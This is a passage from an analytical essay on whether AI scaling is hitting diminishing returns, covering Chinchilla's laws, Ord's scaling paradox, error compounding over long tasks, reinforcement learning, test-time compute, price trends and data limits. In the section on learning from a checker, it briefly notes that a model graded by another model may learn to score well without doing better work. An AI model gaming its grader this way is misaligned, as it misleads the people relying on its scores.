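Extra compute also reduces error less when one of the ingredients, such as training text, is fixed. Suppose a developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens of text but could make the model any size. Even an infinitely large model would eliminate only the size term, leaving the data term unchanged. That would remove just 37% of the reducible error on the original fit, or 52% on the corrected one. This is why the supply of text matters so much to forecasts of a plateau.

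The general shape of the law has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compares three sets of parameter counts for the original models and finds that the main results don't meaningfully change, even though the counts differ by up to 15.2%. Extrapolation is riskier. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that predicts larger training runs better in most of its comparisons. The Chinchilla formula had about six times its rival's error when both were fitted to a restricted set of runs and had to extrapolate furthest, but their errors were nearly equal when both used the full set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating any such law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. The trend in past models is therefore decent evidence about what the next tenfold increase in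 computing power will bring, but much weaker evidence about a ten-thousandfold increase.

The 20-to-1 recipe is best only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects to answer billions of questions may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text. That model will have a higher loss than one trained by the 20-to-1 recipe with the same compute, but each answer will be cheaper to produce.

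### Why the floor is not a limit on ability

The term *E* measures how unpredictable text is. No amount of compute can push the loss below it, but it isn't the ceiling on intelligence that the plateau argument needs. After the words "My sister's name is", nobody can be sure what comes next, however intelligent they are. Writers also choose between synonyms, change the subject and make typing errors. Even a perfect predictor, which gives every continuation its exact odds, would often give the actual next token a low probability. That probability is typically about 18% at a loss of 1.69 and about 15% at Chinchilla's 1.92.

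The gap between those two numbers covers everything that separates Chinchilla from perfect prediction, including whatever it failed to learn about mathematics, law or chess. A model can therefore gain an important ability while its loss hardly changes. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on seeing how a mathematical argument should continue, and that training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%. The model would now usually predict those tokens correctly, but its average loss would have fallen by only ln(9)/1000, or about 0.002, which is about 1% of Chinchilla's reducible error.

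The scaling law also gives optimists reason to worry, because the loss can keep falling as the model gets better at common phrases, even if it makes no progress on the rare tokens that matter. The law alone doesn't show whether this is happening. The value of *E* also varies with the text that a developer trains on and how the software splits that text into tokens. The law covers only pre-training, and a model can improve through reinforcement learning without predicting human text any better.

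### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the best-known case that these laws are bad news. His essay for the research organisation Forethought, *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), begins by noting that people cite the scaling laws as the reason for AI's success, although the laws describe very poor returns. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each model took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Ord points out that in most fields people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a perceptible improvement, and would see the need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing.

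Ord then rearranges Kaplan and colleagues' law to show that, if accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows faster than about the third power. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that developers had halved the error once, with a million times the compute, and could perhaps halve it again with another millionfold increase, but that at a third halving "probably it's game over".

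A million is far more than the 49 or 91 in the worked example because Ord counts the whole loss as error, including the floor, which is the part no system could remove. On Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, no amount of computing power could halve Chinchilla's total loss, since half of 1.92 is below the floor. Ord also observes that the Chinchilla results bend away from a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and he reads this as even worse scaling. But a floor would bend the line in the same way, and subtracting it from the formula makes the line straight again. His definition of "accuracy" as 1 divided by the loss is also arbitrary, and another reasonable definition would give a different exponent. The returns are still poor, but the extreme figures depend heavily on what he chose to measure.

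He argues that better algorithms don't solve the problem. He uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Despite those savings, halving the reducible error still takes the same multiple of compute as before. That is a fair description of the past, but the savings do speed up progress. Together, the two trends make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year. At that pace the reducible error would halve every 1.8 years with the published exponents, or every 1.6 with the corrected ones.

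Ord's answer to the paradox is that AI progress is impressive for the time it has taken, even if it is unimpressive for the resources used. Developers who took the scaling laws as good news, such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, saw that a model could cost thousands of times more than any earlier experiment and still be affordable for a large company. The result could be a system able to do more than half of all human labour. Financial returns may also grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If they grew faster than costs, each model could pay for the next until power, chips or data ran short.

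The essay supports the premise that each gain costs more than the last, but it leaves open whether the gains will be worth the money and does not really predict a plateau. Ord even draws a hopeful conclusion from the inefficiency. People reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so he reasons that a much better way of learning must be possible, and that whoever finds it will have enormous data centres ready to use. He has since argued that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pre-training, which is especially relevant to reasoning models.

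### A wall at 95%?

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Hemant Shukla, who founded a computing centre at Berkeley Lab, relates training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test. He concludes that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points, and that scores will level off near 95%. He treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. This is about the most definite version of the plateau argument so far, and its figures make it possible to check.

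Shukla's method builds in the flattening. A percentage score cannot pass 100, and a test with a few faulty questions has a practical limit somewhat below that. Shukla first tried polynomial curves but set them aside, partly because they never reached the 90% mark. He then chose a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that always levels off. The Gompertz, Richards and Morgan-Mercer-Flodin curves he also tried all level off too, so their agreement at high compute, which he takes as support, can't show that a ceiling exists.

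Shukla's curve is based on little data. He anchors it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and the compute figure for Claude 4.1 is an outsider's estimate because Anthropic doesn't publish it. He also takes his exponent for compute, 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues, but in their law 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.15, far outside the 25% margin of error he allows. A smaller exponent would probably spread the same rise over many more tenfold increases in compute, so each increase would add less, but the curve would level off at a much higher level of compute.

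His figures for the rate don't fit together well either. His headline figure is 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase in computing power, but he also gives gains per tenfold of about 12 points at 10²⁵ operations, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. Starting at 90% and adding gains that shrink at this rate gives a final score near 99%, not 95%.

The biggest problem is the threshold of 90%, which Shukla uses as a stand-in for AGI. On his curve, a model reaches it at about 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4, released in March 2023 and one of his two anchor models, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Ord's figures, which puts it right at the threshold. Yet Shukla plainly doesn't think that AGI has arrived, since he writes that it is highly unlikely to come from large models of this kind. If a system can pass 90% without being AGI, then a ceiling at 95% on the same test is no evidence of whether AGI lies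 above or below that ceiling.

Percentages also make gains near the top of a scale look small. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers, and Shukla estimates that it takes 5.6 times the compute. He presents this as a poor return, "just five additional percentage points", but halving the reducible error in prediction takes 49 or 91 times the compute.

His practical conclusion is more modest than his title. He argues, as many developers would, that scale alone won't lead to AGI, and he expects further gains from better architectures, better training after the first stage and more computation when the model is used.

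### Small gains per step, longer tasks

Halving the errors matters most when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, build their reply to the plateau argument on this point. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*. Assume also that the steps are independent, that *p* stays the same throughout, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *H* steps is then p^H. To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

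p^H = 0.5

H × ln(p) = ln(0.5)

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

*H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A model with the higher accuracy scores less than one percentage point better on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. When *p* is close to 1, *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles *H*.

In the table, the task length doubles in every row, while each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Someone who watched only short tests would see just those shrinking gains.

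| Steps completed half the time | Accuracy needed per step | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 points |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 points |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 points |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| 128 | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

This is what Sinha and colleagues mean by an illusion. Returns on the short test do diminish, but employers often pay people for their time, so the length of the tasks a model can complete may reflect its economic value better than the accuracy of a single answer.

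Even under this formula, longer tasks take much more compute. If the error per step falls in proportion to the reducible error in the scaling law, which is a guess, doubling the length of the task would take 49 to 91 times the compute. Ten times the compute would make tasks only 40 to 50% longer. Returns would still diminish, but task length would have no ceiling. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, task length would double every 1.6 to 1.8 years. Sinha and colleagues cite an early estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks was doubling every seven months, about three times as fast. If both figures are roughly right, pre-training alone can't explain the growth in task length. Other kinds of training, tools, or models that catch their own mistakes must have contributed.

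Sinha and colleagues also tested how well models perform over many steps. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they chose a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers name one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

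The researchers gave this task to seven open models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted much longer, although they had almost no advantage on the first turn, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. The researchers chose not to fit a scaling law to this trend because they had at most four sizes in each model family.

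The models collapsed early because their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. To find out why it fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors there were in a model's past answers, the more new ones it made. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly, but they too got worse when the record contained mistakes.

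Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, could not reliably add more than about six numbers. Among the models that reasoned, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taking a majority vote over many quick answers helped very little.

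The models are from 2025, and the task is artificial. A few lines of code would do it perfectly, so a model with access to tools doesn't need to do it itself. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where a model must also choose among many possible actions. They also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed attempts at three more realistic tests, and judged by hand that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it.

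### Do errors really arrive at a steady rate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of language models, used the same formula for compounding errors before Sinha and colleagues did, in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token carries a fixed risk of error, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun took the error rate as given, while Sinha and colleagues ask what happens when it falls.

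Data on real tasks at first seemed to support a steady risk of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results on research and engineering tasks fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 71% of half-hour ones. Ord reasoned that a task may consist of a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The formula for *H* is based on the same idea.

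Ord later changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) tested whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task by fitting a slightly more flexible model, in which the risk can rise or fall. It appeared to fall as a task went on. Ord now says that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

That is the opposite of the adding task, where the error rate rose. Both results can be true because agents on real tasks can test their work and go back, while the adding task gave models no help in noticing mistakes. Some real tasks may also be too hard for a given agent, which fails them early, so the later data come from the easier tasks. For a buyer, the weakness on shorter tasks may matter more than the strength on longer ones. Even if the risk of error is the same at every step, a model that is 99.9% accurate per step can manage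 only about 10 steps if the user needs the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, compared with 693 if half the time is enough. Hamilton's result suggests that high reliability is even harder to reach than this calculation implies.

### Errors that no amount of training removes

Models can handle ever-longer tasks only if their error rate can approach zero. If 1% of steps went wrong however large the model was, and nothing corrected the errors, the limit would stay at 69 steps. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks do have a permanent minimum error rate, because the request doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer.

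Majumdar measures this with a "reliability ceiling", the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. Suppose a question could have eight equally likely answers (three bits of uncertainty) and its wording narrows them to two (one bit). The wording has resolved two of the three bits, so the ceiling is two-thirds. He proves that no model of any size or design can exceed this ceiling, because processing the input cannot add information to it.

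If the missing information exists somewhere, such as in a company's files or a patient's test results, a search tool or a follow-up question can raise the ceiling, even to 1 if nothing else is missing. For other tasks, such as writing a poem, the right output depends on taste, and no extra document would settle it. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs already have a ceiling of 1, so the theory puts no limit on how far the error rate can fall in these areas. Long chains of correct steps also matter most there.

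Majumdar, like LeCun, concludes that the chance of an acceptable output falls exponentially with its length. If every token has a probability of at least *ε* of making the output unacceptable, the chance that an output of *L* tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL). Periodic checking slows the decay. He expects this to work well for code, where a checker can catch many faults close to where they occur, and badly for poetry, whose quality depends on the whole. But he assumes in his proof that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption fails when a reasoning model writes "that can't be right" and starts again, or when an agent runs its program and repairs it after it fails.

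He also offers some evidence from public benchmarks. Among tests where the best models score about the same, top scores are nearly perfect in mathematics but have stalled well below the maximum on most writing tests. This fits his theory, but he calls it an illustration, and disagreement among judges may also help explain the stalled writing scores. He thinks both sides of the argument about a "wall" are partly right, because scaling improves performance at different speeds and up to different limits depending on the task.

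Those ceilings may not lie below general intelligence. The proof relies only on what the answerer sees, so it applies equally to a person given only the same prompt. A novelist could not guess the exact story a stranger had in mind either, and most definitions of AGI require a system only to match people.

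## Did reasoning models escape diminishing returns or postpone them?

Increasing pre-training compute tenfold removes only about a third of the reducible error, so companies had good reason to look for gains elsewhere. From late 2024 they found them in reasoning models, and progress sped up. The frontier score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. But returns to reinforcement learning and to longer thinking also diminish, and much of the early gain was cheap only because companies had spent so little on either before.

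### Why GPT-5 took less training than GPT-4.5

Up to GPT-4, each generation of GPT took roughly 70 to 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute but disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Six months later, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at coding, search and many other useful tasks, although it very likely took less compute to train.

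Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop by comparing costs. Until 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on all later training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling the later training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. If pre-training costs $200 million and later training $2 million, tripling pre-training adds $400 million, while tripling later training adds $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques got the same performance with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million, and the same $2 million of later training. It bases this tenfold saving on limited data and warns that the size varies from test to test.

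OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same later training, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Such training takes many trial runs and specially prepared problems. Trials on a large model are slow and expensive, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding.

The saving was bound to run out. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and further increases would then steeply raise total training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought this pace could not last much more than another year, and it expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

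Companies had reason to move their money once they found something cheaper than pre-training, even if pre-training still worked. Some people nevertheless took the shift as proof that it had stopped working. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2024 that results from pre-training had plateaued, though his new company had far less money than its rivals and so had an interest in that view. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow checked the claim against eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Test scores rose with pre-training compute across those models, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicts. The comparison is rough because it mixes two companies' models.

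### Learning from a checker

When a problem has a definite answer, a computer program can cheaply supply the scores for reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model writes, say, 16 solutions to a maths problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. If four solutions are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training raises the probability of the tokens in right solutions and lowers the probability of those in wrong ones, in proportion to these differences. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or starting again.

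If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and must keep finding harder ones as it improves.

Reinforcement learning also extracts very little information from each attempt. Marking a solution right or wrong provides at most one bit, even if the solution is 10,000 tokens long, whereas pre-training corrects the model at every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

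Mathematics and code suit this method because answer keys and software tests can mark huge numbers of attempts. However, Jack Morris's *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* points out that compiling programs and running tests can take so long that ordinary processors, rather than AI chips, hold up training. No comparable test exists for a marketing plan or a eulogy. Human graders are slow, and if another model grades the work, the model in training may learn to score well without doing better work.

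Much of developers' effort since the first reasoning models has gone into fields other than mathematics and coding, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). *WorkFactory*, an October 2026 paper, aims to turn professionals' requests into executable tasks that agents can train on.

### A hundredfold here, ten-thousandfold there

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. One plotted the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. On both charts, the compute axis was logarithmic and covered about a hundredfold range, and the points lay close to a straight line.

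Ord found that a hundred times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A model on this line that scores 20% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning would score 50% with 10,000 and 80% with 100,000, so the first 30 points take 9,000 extra tokens and the next 30 take 90,000. Ord found about the same slope for Anthropic's first reasoning model, and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, though some other models and tests level off sooner.

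Reinforcement learning had half the slope. A hundred times as much of it raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 15 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute. To find how much extra thinking, *T*, is worth the same as multiplying reinforcement learning by *R*, set the two gains equal:

30 × log₁₀(T) = 15 × log₁₀(R)

T = √R

Ord checked this rule against later models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, which should be worth about 3.2 (√10) times as much thinking. On OpenAI's charts, o1 did need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests. That would fit another tenfold increase, but Ord had no independent figure for how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, so this check is weak.

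Poor returns did not matter much while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. In the table below, pre-training stays at 1 unit while reinforcement learning grows tenfold with each row. By Ord's rule, each tenfold increase brings the same gain.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Total training cost before | Total training cost after | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
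| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

The first tenfold increase raises the total cost by 9%, and the last multiplies it by about nine. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row in July 2025. That November, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and then the end of cheap gains from this source.

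Ord also estimated how much more reinforcement learning would match the leap from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pre-training. Earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that this much extra pre-training improves a model about as much as 1,000 times the thinking. By the square-root rule, the same improvement would take a million times the reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, Ord calculates that this would mean replacing every chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each and using five years of the world's electricity.

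That figure comes from multiplying several rough exchange rates, and it assumes that the methods never improve. Epoch AI objects that Ord estimated his slopes from a handful of data points, and that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it cost so little. It cites a study in which a better training method had more than twice the slope of a common one. Twice the slope would cut the 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over to models of that scale, but the result shows how sensitive Ord's estimate is to the training method.

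Ord and Epoch AI agree that longer outputs account for much of the gain from reasoning models. Ord compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. The reasoning model was only a little better when the answers were of equal length, and most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times as long. Ord concludes that the new training mainly gives a model more time, without making it much more intelligent. But Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before, even with unlimited time. The square-root rule can't capture this added ability, because it compares models that have already learned to use the time.

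### When more work stops helping

A straight line on Ord's charts means that extra thinking keeps helping, but each gain takes more thinking than the last. On some tasks, extra thinking stops helping because nothing is left to gain. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a coding agent on five software tasks. On one of them, the agent working from the original description succeeded 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort, so the maximum setting could hardly do better. Giving the agent a more structured description helped just as much, and across ten such versions it succeeded 99.6% of the time.

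Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* that agents levelled off far below a perfect score. They gave ten models 496 long tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Each model had the tools for every kind of task available at once and had to work out which ones it needed. This alone lowered average scores by 7% to 31% compared with giving each model only the relevant tools.

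The researchers then tested five of the models at several context budgets, measured in tokens. Context is the text a model works from, including its own earlier steps and tool results. Every run started from scratch, and if an agent tried to finish early, the researchers told it to keep working until it used up the budget. Scores mostly rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

To decide where a plateau begins, Li and colleagues compare each budget with the next larger one. They take the average gain across questions and calculate a lower bound, which the true gain should exceed with 95% confidence:

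C = d − 1.645 × s × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

- *d* is the average gain in accuracy.
- *s* is its margin of chance variation, which the researchers estimate by redrawing the sample of questions 10,000 times.
- *n* is the number of questions they used, and *N* is the number in the full collection.

If *C* is above zero, the gain counts as statistically significant. The plateau is the largest budget that still brought a significant gain over the previous budget.

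Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was tested on 189 of 1,909 search questions with budgets of 64,000, 80,000, 96,000, 112,000 and 128,000 tokens. The first three increases brought significant gains, each by a smaller margin than the last. The lower bound on the gain from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens was −4.5 percentage points, so the plateau is at 112,000.

The score may still be rising even if the lower bound is below zero. The researchers tried each question only once per budget. If a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong from one budget to the next, the average gain would have to reach about 5 points to count as significant. A model that was still improving by less than that would appear to have hit a plateau. Smaller steps between budgets would make this more likely, since each would bring a smaller gain.

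The flattening itself is harder to dismiss because it appeared in several models and kinds of task. It persisted when two of the agents summarised their progress or took advice from GPT-5, although the advice raised scores. Part of the cause may be that agents had to continue when they would otherwise have stopped, and sometimes abandoned a correct answer. The study tested models from 2025 and left out methods that compress an agent's history to make room for more work.

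Li and colleagues tried spending the extra compute on separate attempts instead. With four attempts rather than one, the chance that at least one was right rose by about half. But the models often failed to pick out the right attempt, and GPT-5 was generally even worse at judging their work. If a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, more attempts lead to more solved problems. Without a checker, the user may never see the correct answer the model found.

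### Falling prices and rising bills

Unlike training, longer thinking adds to the cost of answering every question. Ord expects this cost to grow as companies rely more on long reasoning. Epoch AI replies that the added cost is temporary, because any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both answers. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They then estimated how the cost of reaching the same score changed over time, using only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

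The cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. The cost of running the best model available rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Suppose the best system today costs $100 per task. If the cost of matching it falls fivefold in a year while the cost of the best system triples, a user could then get today's ability for $20 or something better for $300.

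Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, scores improved about half as fast. Holding cost fixed made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved models in those two areas without directly raising the cost of using them. That would count against Ord's view that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making models think longer.

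Other estimates of the fall in prices differ widely. In September 2026 Epoch AI put it at thirteenfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a measure of capability based on test scores, and found that the price per token at a given capability fell by only about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7) between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The entire decline came in 2025, and the price was roughly flat in the first seven months of 2026.

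Zhu's index covers the whole market, while most other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. This explains only part of the gap, because even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest models above a capability threshold, the price per token fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold. The studies also cover different periods, and a price per token doesn't reflect any saving from models that need fewer tokens.

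Users ultimately care about the price of a finished task, but the data on that are much weaker. Zhu published an estimate in August 2026 and withdrew it in November. It applied a single measurement of each model's token use, taken that summer, to all the earlier months. The revised estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in price. They cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure, so they can't confirm or refute it.

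Epoch AI gives an example in which token use did fall. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI concedes that prices may fall more slowly in future. Developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and these cheap models tend to do better on standard tests than in unfamiliar situations.

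If costs fall as quickly as the faster estimates suggest, high running costs would delay the spread of a general system by a few years but not prevent it. In February 2026, Epoch AI put the yearly fall at five- to tenfold. At the tenfold rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Anyone who always needs the newest abilities would keep paying the higher price.

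### A one-off gain or a lasting source of progress?

Companies can scale up reinforcement learning from almost nothing only once. To find out whether progress continues after that, researchers have to separate the gains from better models from the gains from bigger budgets. METR (2026) describes two useful measures: the score a model reaches with ample spending, and the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. If reasoning models were a one-off gain, new models would eventually stop improving on both measures and would beat older ones only by thinking for longer.

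That had not happened by the end of 2025. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens, and the FrontierMath example shows a large saving at the same score. But both comparisons come from the period when companies could still increase reinforcement learning fairly cheaply, so later models are a better test. The Capabilities Index kept rising steadily until September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4 appeared to reach the expensive part of the curve. This is some evidence against a one-off gain, although the index does not hold spending fixed.

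Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. With spending growing that fast, the logarithmic curve in the first section would produce a steady rise in scores, with diminishing returns but no ceiling. If spending levelled off and scores kept rising at a similar rate, better methods would be the likely cause, whereas a stall would mean that the earlier progress had depended on growing budgets.

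Thinking time can keep rising for a while as computing capacity grows. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and its capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. If companies spent all of that growth in agent capacity on longer thinking, scores on a test like AIME would rise by about 20 points a year, based on Ord's slope, but much of the new capacity will go to new users.

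Progress would also have to extend to work that a program can't grade. Models could keep improving at mathematics and coding while stalling on open-ended work, and they would then fall short of any definition of AGI that requires the ability to do most cognitive tasks. The slopes Ord measured can't rule this out, because every test he used has an answer key or an automatic check.

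## Could data, chips, electricity or money run short before general intelligence?

Developers' computing budgets have been growing several-fold a year, and that can't go on forever. Developers could run short of training text, chips, electricity or money. In 2024 electricity looked like the tightest constraint. By late 2026 money looks at least as tight. Growth in computing power will probably slow around the end of the decade, which would delay progress, perhaps by years, but would not by itself stop it.

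### The 2024 baseline

Most discussions of these limits start from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from August 2024. The compute behind the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated how large a run four different constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
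| Electricity, across a network of US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Latency limits how many batches of data a model can train on in a few months, because the model has to finish one batch before it starts the next, and signals take time to travel between chips. Current training runs are far from this limit, and better connections between chips would raise it.

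Taking the four together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first and chips next. Its September 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could continue until 2030. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

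As far as outsiders can tell, training runs have kept up with the baseline. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 2030 figure is 400 times that. At fourfold growth a year, developers would reach that level in late 2029, 4.3 years after Grok 4's release in July 2025. But companies publish so little about their recent models that the trend since 2025 is partly guesswork.

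### Running out of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study they later updated with figures for 2024, estimated the stock of public text from the size of Google's index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimate a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

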